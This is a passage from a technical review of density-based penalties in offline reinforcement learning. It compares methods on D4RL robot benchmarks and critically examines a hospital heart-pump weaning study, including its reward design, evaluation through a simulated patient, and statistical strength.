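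Choosing the best λ in hindsight for each of the twelve D4RL datasets would raise the average from 80.1 to 86.8, above every competing method in the comparison. Nearly all of that gain comes from two hopper datasets, and picking the best of five noisy scores exaggerates it. Still, it shows that the case against penalties rests partly on using the same penalty for every dataset. The difficulty, as with GORMPO, is choosing λ without a simulator. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's settings in the real simulator, so their method has a similar problem.

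The result also doesn't transfer directly to density penalties. At λ = 5, the disagreement penalty subtracts about 5 from the reward for a familiar hopper step, and a good policy earns only about 3.6 per step. GORMPO subtracts nothing from about 99% of ordinary records. A strong density penalty could still make an agent too cautious, but it wouldn't make the reward for normal hopping negative. Ni and colleagues also kept the other settings at values they had chosen for λ = 0, which puts the penalised versions at a disadvantage.

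### When a penalty helps

An earlier experiment with a learned density suggests the opposite. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt trained a network to score each state-action pair between 0 and 1, with scores close to 1 for recorded actions and lower for unfamiliar ones. Their method, MoMo, uses the score to keep the policy near recorded actions, lower the critic's training targets, and stop rollouts.

Removing only the penalty on the critic lowered the total score over twelve D4RL datasets by 12.5%. The score fell most on the hopper medium-replay dataset, from 104.0 to 68.1. On data from random policies, however, removing the penalty improved two of the three scores. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' finding that strong penalties are especially harmful on low-quality data, where they keep the agent close to bad behaviour.

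The two studies' results seem to conflict on when to stop a rollout. MoMo multiplies the scores along the rollout and stops when the product falls below 0.95, so a rollout whose steps each score 0.99 ends after six steps. Lowering this limit to values as low as 0.80 allowed longer rollouts but reduced performance. In NEUBAY, rollouts stopped earlier when Ni and colleagues lowered the limit from the highest disagreement in the dataset to the 90th percentile, and the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

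The difference probably comes from the critic. MoMo restrains the critic with a penalty and a constraint on the policy, so longer rollouts mainly add prediction errors. NEUBAY has neither, and relies on long rollouts to reduce the critic's influence. A penalty should therefore matter most when rollouts must be short, for example because the dynamics model becomes unreliable after a few steps.

A penalty also makes more sense when the recorded behaviour is good but narrow, because the agent then has good actions to stay close to and little information about the alternatives. If the recorded behaviour is poor but varied, a penalty may rule out actions that would improve on it.

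Whether the agent can experiment after deployment also matters, though less on these robots than we would expect from the theory behind NEUBAY. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose slightly on NeoRL, so adaptation during an episode can't explain most of the method's success on those benchmarks. Memory was essential in the mazes, where removing it cut the average over the four that NEUBAY could partly solve from 43.2 to 1.3.

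None of these scores measures how much harm an agent does by entering unfamiliar states. A fall that only lowers the return in a simulator may break the hardware on a real machine, where a safer policy with a slightly lower average return may be the better choice. Ni and colleagues accept this, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties when safety matters more than average performance.

Neither GORMPO nor NEUBAY tested a thresholded density penalty on rollouts of several hundred steps. The critic would have much less influence in such a test, so the results would depend more on whether the flow correctly identifies where the dynamics model fails.

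## Experiments on hospital data

Medicine is a natural setting for testing a density penalty because nobody may experiment freely on patients and their records have a predictable gap. Most patients receive adequate treatment, so few records show what happens when someone receives too little.

Tumay and colleagues tested GORMPO on hospital records, in a task where the agent adjusts a heart pump. A rollout can cover most of an episode, so the critic's overestimates have less chance to accumulate than in the robot tasks. The result should therefore depend more on the penalty.

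### Weaning a patient off a heart pump

In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood to supply the organs. Doctors can insert a small pump through a blood vessel to take over part of the work of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. As the heart recovers, they turn the pump down in stages, a process called weaning. Tumay and colleagues note in their CORMPO paper that weaning practice varies considerably between care teams.

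The dataset contains 17,865 samples from 379 patients, or about 47 per patient. Every hour the agent chooses one of eight pump levels, from P2 to P9. Samples from the same patient resemble each other, so the dataset holds less information about how different people respond than its size suggests. It has the fewest records of patients who did badly at a low pump level. A weaning policy needs these records most, because they show what happens when support is reduced too soon.

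The dynamics model may also be wrong where records are plentiful. Clinicians probably turn the pump down mainly for patients they think are recovering, and they judge this partly from signs that the data don't include. A model could then learn that low pump levels go with good blood pressure, and predict that turning the pump down is harmless for a patient who still needs it. If the records contain many stable patients at low levels, GORMPO's penalty would miss this error, just as it misses the false prediction that the hopper snaps upright.

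### Reward, weaning score and abrupt changes

The reward measures the patient's condition. It starts at zero and falls when a measurement leaves its acceptable range:

| Measurement | Range with no deduction | Deduction outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean arterial pressure | 60 mmHg or more | 0.35 per mmHg |
| Average mean arterial pressure | Up to 106 mmHg | 0.06 per mmHg |
| Lowest pulsatility (the swing in pressure with each beat) | 20 to 50 | 0.35 per unit below, 0.05 per unit above |
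| Lowest heart rate (h) | 59 to 91 beats per minute | (h − 75)²/250 − 1 |

For example, the penalty is 3.5 for a minimum pressure of 50 mmHg and 1.5 for a minimum heart rate of 100. Tumay and colleagues then standardise the total and clip it to between −2 and 2.

Some of these choices matter for safety. Because the formula uses the lowest heart rate, a racing heart is not penalised if the rate was normal at some point in the period. Clipping can give a very bad hour and a catastrophic one the same reward. The formula also has no term for the pump level, so the agent receives the same reward for a patient with normal readings at P9 as at P3 and has no direct incentive to wean patients.

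A separate weaning score averages the policy's hourly scores over the hours in which the patient is stable. The policy scores 1 or 2 for an hour if it lowers the pump by that many levels, −1 if it raises the pump, and 0 otherwise.

"Stable" here means only that blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility are changing slowly. A patient with a steady pressure of 45 mmHg would count as stable, although the reward treats anything below 60 as harmful. A high weaning score is therefore a good sign only if the reward is high too. A simulator that predicts overly smooth readings would also classify too many hours as stable.

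The third measure, the action change penalty, adds up all changes of more than two pump levels from one hour to the next. Lower values are better, because abrupt changes can destabilise a patient. Tumay and colleagues warn that a value of zero is undesirable, since the pump level has to be lowered eventually. But a policy that lowers the pump one level per hour also scores zero under their formula, so the measure doesn't discourage gradual weaning.

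### How GORMPO performed

Over five training runs, GORMPO with RealNVP beat the competing methods by 17% on reward and 13% on weaning score. RealNVP and the neural ODE were the two best density models on these measures, and RealNVP had the highest average weaning score. But SPOT, a model-free method that uses a variational autoencoder to keep the policy near recorded actions, made the fewest abrupt changes, the third measure.

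The percentages are hard to interpret because neither scale has a natural zero. Standardising puts the average recorded reward at zero, and the weaning score can be negative. The results for MOBILE, from a larger comparison with ten runs and 1,000 test episodes, give a sense of scale:

- Its reward was 0.589, with a standard deviation of 0.115 between runs.
- Its weaning score was −0.434, so it raised the pump in at least 43% of stable hours.
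- Its action change penalty was 3.485, equivalent to one jump of three or four levels per episode.

If the best competitor in the five-run comparison had a reward close to MOBILE's, a 17% improvement would be about 0.10. That is smaller than the standard deviation of MOBILE's reward across runs. If both methods varied that much, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

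Tumay and colleagues compared GORMPO only with other learned policies. A useful addition would be a simple rule that lowers the pump by one level after every stable hour. By construction, its weaning score would be close to 1 until the pump reached P2, far above MOBILE's. Its reward in the simulator would show whether turning the pump down in those hours is safe, and whether a learned policy improves on the rule.

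They conclude that exact likelihoods are essential on this dataset, because RealNVP and the neural ODE led to better policies than the variational autoencoder and the diffusion model. But the penalty from the latter two was always zero, so the experiment compared an active penalty with no penalty and gives little evidence about exact versus approximate likelihoods. It also can't show the effect of a lower λ or a better likelihood bound, since changing λ has no effect when the penalty it multiplies is zero.

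Without a penalty, GORMPO is the same as MBPO. Yet Tumay and colleagues report that the versions with the variational autoencoder and the diffusion model, whose penalties were inactive, made fewer abrupt changes than MBPO. Chance or some other difference in settings must explain this, and either could also have contributed to RealNVP's lead.

The policy with the best average score can still leave a stable patient on the pump. In one simulated example, the RealNVP policy adjusted the pump so little that its weaning score was zero, while the variational autoencoder and neural ODE versions weaned successfully and kept the patient stable. This single example doesn't change which policy scores best on average.

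### CORMPO and the case for a flow

CORMPO, the predecessor that used kernel density estimation, addressed the same weaning task. Its 13,399 training samples are three-quarters of 17,865, so the two studies probably used the same records. Besides applying a linear density penalty, CORMPO adjusts the reward to reflect clinical knowledge. Tumay and colleagues evaluated policies with a "digital twin" they built, a transformer network that predicts how a patient's circulation responds to the pump.

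Across real and synthetic data, CORMPO's reported reward was 28% higher than that of other offline algorithms, and its scores on clinical measures were 82.6% better. It had the highest reward and the fewest abrupt changes, but behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded clinicians, had the best weaning score. A method can therefore improve the simulated patient's condition without weaning better than the clinicians it learned from.

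A flow should suit the hospital data better than kernel density estimation because the data have 73 dimensions. Tumay and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of imagined transitions under both kinds of model. Kernel density estimation barely distinguished between many of the unfamiliar transitions, whose likelihoods formed a single spike. The flow, a neural ODE, avoided this problem.

That advantage may not affect the policy, because GORMPO's tanh flattens the same differences. RealNVP did better than kernel density estimation in GORMPO, but replacing it with RealNVP in CORMPO lowered the reward. The form of the penalty may matter as much as the density model.

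### Testing a policy on a simulated patient

GORMPO's hospital results also come from the digital twin, and no patient received treatment chosen by these policies. The twin has the least training data for unstable patients at low pump levels, where a mistaken weaning decision would do the most harm.

In one example from the GORMPO paper, Tumay and colleagues start from a case with a low pump level and a low reward, which they describe as out-of-distribution. They treat hourly reductions as the ideal policy because the twin predicts that blood pressure will stay above the clinical threshold. If that prediction is wrong for this unusual patient, policies that follow the ideal are dangerous.

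Training and evaluation could also share errors. GORMPO trains its policy in one learned model and tests it in another, which is better than using the same model for both. But if both models were trained on records in which clinicians turned the pump down only for recovering patients, both may underestimate the danger of turning it down for other patients. A policy could exploit that error during training and still score well in the test. Choosing λ with the twin adds to this risk.

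These errors could also count against a density penalty. If the twin predicts outcomes that are too good in rare situations, it would overrate policies that go there, including those with no penalty, and make the cautious policy look worse than it is. The ranking of methods is therefore uncertain, as well as their absolute scores. To check the twin, researchers could hold back the records of patients whose support fell early and compare its predictions with what happened to them. Average accuracy over all patients could be good even if these predictions were poor, because so few records come from this group.

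Even an accurate six-hour simulation leaves out what happens later. If a patient tolerated a lower pump level for an afternoon but deteriorated overnight, the reward would not include the deterioration.

Independent checks will be difficult because the dataset is proprietary. One of the four authors, Elise Jortberg, works for Abiomed, which makes heart pumps of this kind. Her affiliation is a reason to want the results replicated by a group with no commercial interest, on data from other hospitals.

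### Common practice and safe practice

A density penalty keeps an agent close to what clinicians usually did, which may not be what they should have done. If many teams leave stable patients on high support for too long, that habit has high density, so GORMPO doesn't penalise it. It may also penalise the agent for following a safer approach that only a few teams use. Tumay and colleagues point to the recorded pump levels as evidence that clinicians' behaviour is not always optimal.

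*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating familiarity and safety separately. Its algorithm, OGSRL, also builds on kernel density estimation, but it uses constraints where GORMPO and CORMPO use a penalty. One constraint, the "guardian", keeps the patient's states and treatments within a region that the clinical data support, but lets the policy depart from what clinicians did there. The second constraint limits a safety cost based on medical knowledge of dangerous physiological values. Yan and colleagues explain that it offers protection even where the training data contain unsafe treatment.

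The guardian limits the probability that a trajectory leaves the supported region, so a designer can set an acceptable rate directly. A reward penalty cannot reliably enforce such a rate. The same approach would suit the heart pump, where a designer could require blood pressure to stay above 60 mmHg with a chosen probability. GORMPO's reward only penalises low pressure, and improvements elsewhere can offset that penalty.

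Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the public MIMIC-III collection of intensive-care records. They estimated 78% lower mortality and 51% more reward than under the clinicians' treatment. It is hard to believe that choosing better among existing treatments would reduce deaths that much, and the estimate is more likely optimistic. As with the heart pump, no patient received the recommended treatment.

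Yan and colleagues compared the two constraints and report that the guardian reduced the shift away from recorded patient states and improved the reward. They attribute better compliance with the safety limits to the guardian and the safety constraint together. They still needed medical knowledge to specify which states near the data were dangerous.

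## Comparisons with other ways of using the density

GORMPO subtracts its density penalty from the rewards of imagined steps. Other algorithms use a learned density to limit which actions the policy can choose, to lower the critic's values or to end rollouts. Many of them model only how common an action was in a given state, not how common the state was.

### Familiar actions and familiar states

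Let β(a | s) be the density with which the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data, chose action a in state s. The density of a state-action pair is then a product:

p(s, a) = p(s) · β(a | s)

A limit on β(a | s) restricts the action without accounting for p(s), the density of the state in the data. If the hopper leans far forward in only a handful of records, always with about the same torque, that torque has a high β(a | s) at that lean. An action limit therefore allows it, although the dynamics model has hardly any data there. The joint density p(s, a) would be low because p(s) is low.

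A model-free algorithm can ignore p(s) during training because the next state in its critic's target comes from the records, so only the next action can be unfamiliar. A model-based algorithm also generates states, so it needs some check on those too. After deployment, any agent can drift into unfamiliar states, where a flow's estimate of β(a | s) is an extrapolation. For this reason, OGSRL's constraint on hospital treatments covers both states and actions.

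### Restricting the policy

The density β(a | s) can be used as a constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CPED, which estimates this density with a Flow-GAN, a normalising flow trained both to maximise likelihood and to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real data. CPED uses the density to identify a safe region, then lets the policy search for better actions inside it.

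As long as CPED's constraint holds, the policy can't choose actions outside the safe region, even if the critic overestimates their value, whereas a large enough predicted reward can outweigh GORMPO's penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that CPED can find the optimal critic values, and report higher returns than existing methods on standard offline tasks. But the region depends on the accuracy of the flow. If the flow leaves too much density between two clusters of actions, the actions in between may be treated as safe.

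In *Let Offline RL Flow*, Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) build the restriction into the policy's output. They fit a flow to the recorded actions, conditional on the state, and freeze it. The policy then outputs a point z in the flow's base space, and the inverse flow turns z into an action.

If the policy chooses a z that the flow maps to an action, a Gaussian base restricts it very little, because a z far from the origin can map to an action unlike any in the data. Earlier methods of this kind clipped z to a fixed range, but the best range depends on the dataset. When Akimov and colleagues tried clipping on walker2d, the best limit was 3 for the medium data, 2 for medium-replay and 1 for medium-expert. They replaced the Gaussian with a uniform distribution on a cube from −1 to 1. A tanh keeps the policy's output inside the cube, so there is no range to tune.

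The cube doesn't remove bridges either. Part of it still has to map to the actions between two clusters, and the policy can choose that part without penalty. The training objective makes that choice less likely because it also pulls the policy's actions towards recorded ones, with more weight on those that the critic rates highly.

On nine D4RL robot datasets, the method averaged 81.9 over three runs. AWAC, the algorithm it builds on, averaged 76.2, and PLAS, which uses a variational autoencoder for the same purpose, averaged 57.8. Returning to an unclipped Gaussian base made performance much worse on all three halfcheetah datasets. The boundary of the base space therefore has a large effect on performance, even though both flows fitted the data almost equally well.

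### Lowering the critic's values

A density can also determine which actions the critic should undervalue, without determining by how much. In *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) take states from the records, draw actions from the current policy, and rank them by Flow-GAN density. They leave the critic's target unchanged for the N densest samples and lower it to Q − ωH for the rest, where H is the spread among several critics and ω is a weight adjusted during training.

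Since the method exempts a fixed number of actions, N, from the penalty, the density needed to avoid it varies from batch to batch. The method still penalises some actions when every sampled action is familiar, and it exempts N of them when none is. On walker2d's medium dataset, an N of 100 worked better than 50, 600 or 1,100. It is also unclear whether rare states affect the ranking, because Wang, Li and colleagues describe the density as that of the behaviour policy but write the formula for a trajectory.

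They tested this sampling step, which they call density truncation, by adding it to three existing algorithms that penalise unfamiliar actions. Over fifteen D4RL datasets with four runs each, the average score rose from 66.7 to 75.9 for CQL, from 75.0 to 79.2 for PBRL and from 78.8 to 83.0 for MCQ. Scores improved in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The gains suggest that the original algorithms were also penalising actions that the data covered well.

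Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the flow's density to set the size of the penalty as well. They fit a continuous flow to β(a | s) and give each of the policy's actions a weight

w = max(0, 1 − β̂(a | s)/ε)

where β̂ is the fitted density and ε a threshold. The critic's training loss then gains a term α·w·Q(s, a), which pushes down the values of low-density actions.

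For finite sets of states and actions, the effect follows from a short calculation. Write T for the critic's ordinary target. The part of the loss that involves Q(s, a) is

α·π(a | s)·w·Q(s, a) + β(a | s)·(Q(s, a) − T)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = T − α·w·π(a | s) / (2β(a | s))

Suppose α = 1, ε = 0.02, the flow is exact and the policy picks the action 40% of the time. If the behaviour policy picked the action 2% of the time, the value is unchanged. It falls by 10 at 1% and by 90 at 0.2%.

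The weight w levels off much as GORMPO's tanh does. For a log-density shortfall of d, w equals 1 − e^(−d), which is already 0.95 at d = 3. But dividing by β(a | s) keeps the reduction growing, so in this idealised setting the critic still reduces the value of a very unusual action more than that of a rather unusual one. A neural critic will follow the formula only roughly, because changing the value of one action also changes the values of similar ones.

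For mazes, Chae and colleagues set ε to the lowest density of any recorded action, which a single outlier could make very small. For the D4RL robots, they set it to the density of the action recorded in the same state. Even a policy that imitated the data perfectly would fall below this second threshold about half the time, because its action and the recorded one would be two draws from the same distribution.

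The penalty improved scores. FQL, which keeps the policy near a flow's samples but does not change the critic, averaged 71.8 on nine D4RL robot datasets and 83.5 on six D4RL mazes. Flow Actor-Critic, which uses the penalty, averaged 88.2 on the robot datasets and 90.5 on the mazes.

Chae and colleagues also tested the critic more directly by drawing up to 50 actions from the policy at each step and executing the one with the highest estimated value. FQL got significantly worse as the number of candidates grew, but Flow Actor-Critic did not. One would expect FQL's decline if its critic overrated some unfamiliar actions.

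### What the density added on three shared datasets

The gain over each base algorithm is a better basis for comparing these methods than the total score, because the base algorithms differ so much. The table averages scores over the complete medium datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. The last row is GORMPO's RealNVP penalty added to MOBILE.

| Base algorithm | Use of the density | Without | With |
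|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Exempts dense actions from the critic's penalty | 56.5 | 66.5 |
| AWAC | Policy acts in the flow's base space | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| FQL | Sets the critic's penalty | 68.5 | 80.7 |
| PBRL | Exempts dense actions from the critic's penalty | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| MCQ | Exempts dense actions from the critic's penalty | 76.3 | 82.7 |
| MOBILE | Reward penalty | 89.8 | 88.7 |

The five weaker algorithms gained between about 5 and 12 points, and the strongest, MOBILE, gained nothing. A reward penalty may be a worse way to use the density, or MOBILE may have had little left to gain. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody has added a reward penalty to CQL or density truncation to MOBILE. MOBILE's own score may also come from a longer training run.

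### Strong results without a critic penalty

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) leaves the critic unpenalised and uses the flow as the policy. The policy maximises the critic's value while three terms keep it near the data: the log-likelihood it assigns to recorded actions, and the squared and absolute distances between its actions and the recorded ones.

GORMPO's density penalty depends on how common the agent's actions are in the data, while ReBRAC-v2's likelihood term depends on how likely the policy is to choose the recorded actions. The likelihood term penalises occasional actions unlike any in the data much less. A policy that imitates the data 99% of the time and takes such actions the other 1% loses only about 0.01 nats of average log-likelihood.

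That may be why likelihood alone worked badly. On six tasks, the full objective averaged 63.7, the two distance terms alone averaged 57.7, and the likelihood term alone averaged 18.7, even after Tarasov and Katzschmann retuned its weight. But Ghugare and Eysenbach had already trained a similar flow policy with likelihood as its only restraint, so the poor result may depend on the rest of the training setup.

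On ten categories of tasks from OGBench, a harder collection of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, ReBRAC-v2 averaged 74.8. Flow Actor-Critic averaged 60.3 in the original paper, but 50.2 when Tarasov and Katzschmann reran it with its released code and settings. More than half of that difference comes from two ant mazes, and in the larger one the score was 23.0 originally and 0.2 in the rerun. ReBRAC-v2 has the higher average either way, but on a task with two cubes to move it scored 8.3, against 26.0 for the rerun. On the six D4RL mazes, ReBRAC-v2 scored 90.2, about the same as the 90.5 that Chae and colleagues report for their own method.

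ReBRAC-v2 also does well on a version of the test that FQL failed. Choosing the best of eight sampled actions, judged by the lowest of its four critics' estimates, raised the six-task average by 14%. Even with no penalty, its critics apparently don't overestimate unfamiliar actions enough for this choice to hurt performance.

These results show that a critic penalty isn't necessary for high returns on such tasks. They leave open whether adding one would help, because ReBRAC-v2 differs from Flow Actor-Critic in many other ways and Tarasov and Katzschmann did not try adding a density penalty to it. Some of those differences matter more than the density does. Switching to a common optimiser, with nothing else retuned, cut the six-task average by 65%, while removing the likelihood term cut it by 15%. Tarasov and Katzschmann also used returns from the simulator to search about 600 configurations,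 so an offline user could adopt the configuration they chose but couldn't repeat the search.

### Rewards that draw the agent towards the data

A density can also guide exploration when the agent is free to experiment. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, fit a flow to a few demonstrations and use its log-density as a potential. In the simplest kind of potential-based shaping, the potential Φ depends only on the state, and the reward becomes

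r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add up the extra terms along a trajectory, with discounting, and nearly all of them cancel. The +γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. If the potential is bounded and the task never ends, or the potential is zero at the end, what remains is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀)

The return of every policy starting from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. GORMPO's penalty terms don't cancel, and their sum, −λ Σ γᵗ u_t, depends on the trajectory.

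Suppose a familiar route yields a total reward of 10, and another yields 12 but spends five steps far outside the data. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.8 per step lowers the second route's total to 8, so the agent prefers the familiar route. Shaping would leave the second route ahead by 2.

This is an advantage for an agent that learns in the real environment, because poor demonstrations can't change which policy is optimal. Inside a learned simulator it is a drawback. If the extra 2 points come from an error in the dynamics model, shaping preserves that error, whereas a density penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

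Wu and colleagues use a potential that also depends on the action, Φ(s, a) = c·log(p(s, a) + ε), where the small constant ε stops the logarithm from falling without limit. The leftover term is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. Their algorithm adds Φ(s, a) back to the critic's value when it chooses an action, which is necessary to recover the original optimum.

In simulated peg insertion and pick-and-place tasks, the agent trained with flow-based reward shaping learned to reach the goal, while ordinary reinforcement learning never found it. On a simplified insertion task with deliberately bad demonstrations, shaping still led to the optimal policy, whereas the results of an alternative that penalised distance from the demonstrations depended on the penalty's weight. The experiments on a real robot arm used a generative adversarial network, so they are not evidence for flows.

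*IL-flOw* (Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2022) drops the task reward. It fits a flow to an expert's state transitions and rewards the agent with log p(s′ | s), plus a bonus for varied actions. With 40 demonstrations, the agent's return in the real simulator was 3,313 on hopper (expert 3,420) and 4,203 on walker2d (expert 4,370). On halfcheetah it slightly exceeded the expert. The agent needed a million steps of interaction, so these returns aren't comparable with offline scores.

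Chang and colleagues' treatment of states far from the data could also be used in a penalty. They point out that ordinary training gives little control over a flow's density there, and that the resulting reward can be noisy or biased. They therefore train the flow on data with added noise, at many noise levels h, and let the agent choose h as part of its action.

In one dimension, suppose the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the agent is 1 unit from their mean. The log-density is −48.6 with no noise and −1.4 with noise of standard deviation 1, and the noisy value rises gradually as the agent approaches. Close to the data, the density is highest with no noise, so the agent gains by reducing the noise as it returns. GORMPO's tanh penalty gives no such guidance when the agent is 1 unit away.

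### Recovering from unfamiliar states

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) presents Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), which trains an offline agent to return to dense regions. DASP estimates the density of the state that an action leads to, using a variational model rather than a flow. Like GORMPO, it applies a threshold so that the agent gains nothing from seeking ever denser states.

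The density enters the policy's training objective and leaves the reward unchanged. Jiang and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and train the policy to choose actions that lead from the noisy states back to common ones. A limit on β(a | s) alone can't train the policy to do this, because it doesn't depend on where the action leads.

They then tested recovery directly by pushing the simulated robots off course during evaluation. Under the strongest pushes, the table compares their scores with those of two other methods, all trained on medium data:

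| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 35.4 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| OSR-10 | 50.8 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| DASP | 54.6 | 89.5 | 89.1 |

RORL smooths the critic and policy against small changes in the state, and OSR-10 uses a separate dynamics model to train the policy to recover. DASP clearly beat RORL but was about level with OSR-10. DASP's scores fell by about 18% from their undisturbed levels on both the hopper and the walker2d, while OSR-10's fell by 10% and 13%. Density is therefore a workable signal for recovery, but it has no clear advantage over OSR-10's dynamics model.

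Without pushes, DASP averaged 89.0 on the fifteen D4RL robot datasets, compared with 84.5 for the method of Wang, Li and colleagues. It is hard to tell how much of DASP's score comes from the density. Cutting the weight of the density term to a tenth its usual value on the halfcheetah and hopper, and to a fifth on the walker2d, lowered the score by only 4 to 7 points, but Jiang and colleagues list no run with the term switched off.

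### The case against penalising everything unfamiliar

All these limits restrict good unfamiliar actions much as they restrict bad ones. When Chae and colleagues let Flow Actor-Critic continue learning in the real environment, it improved less on tasks with a robotic hand than on other tasks. They suggest that the penalty may have kept it from trying promising actions near sparse data.

*Out of Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL via Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) is the published version of the work by Cho, How and Sun on flows over whole transitions. Its algorithm, MOOD-CRL, uses the flow as part of the dynamics model. Instead of penalising the reward, it ends a rollout when log p(s, a, s′, r) falls below a chosen limit. A lower limit lets the agent go further from its data.

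To make predictions outside the data more reliable, the designer supplies a causal graph showing which variables can directly affect which others, such as velocity affecting position. The flow ignores all other connections. In a 15 × 15 grid world, the model trained on the lower twelve rows and then predicted moves in the top three with far smaller errors than an ordinary network. Designers can often draw such a graph for a robot from physics, but nobody has an equally reliable one for a patient in cardiogenic shock.

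Ending the rollout also penalises the agent if the ended rollout counts as a finished episode, because the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. For a good hopper policy at γ = 0.99, that loss is about 360, whereas GORMPO's penalty at λ = 0.8 adds up to at most 80 even if the agent never returns to the data. In a task with negative rewards, the effect reverses, and the agent can avoid further losses by leaving the data.

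In tests with data from the early stages of training, MOOD-CRL roughly tracked the progress of an agent learning in the real environment, while MOPO usually fell behind. This is weak evidence against penalties. The datasets were new, so the scores can't be compared with D4RL results, and the listed settings for MOPO suggest it may have used only one dynamics model where the original used several. The comparison also did not include a version of MOOD-CRL with a reward penalty.

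*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) penalises only some unfamiliar actions. Its method, DOSER, uses diffusion models to detect unfamiliar actions and states. It adds noise to an input, removes the noise, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. For each unfamiliar action, a dynamics model predicts the next state. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state the best familiar action leads to, DOSER adds the difference in value to the critic's target. Otherwise, it trains the critic to move the action's value towards the lowest possible return.

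Wang, Zhou and colleagues report better or competitive results across D4RL, with the clearest advantage on poor-quality data. This fits the earlier evidence from NEUBAY that strong penalties reduce performance most when the recorded behaviour is poor. A flow could replace the diffusion models as the detector with no other change to the method.

The selection depends on the dynamics model correctly predicting the result of an action it has never seen. The model's false prediction of the hopper's recovery from a dangerous lean would pass both tests, because the predicted upright state is familiar and has a high value. GORMPO would only fail to penalise that step, but DOSER would add a bonus.
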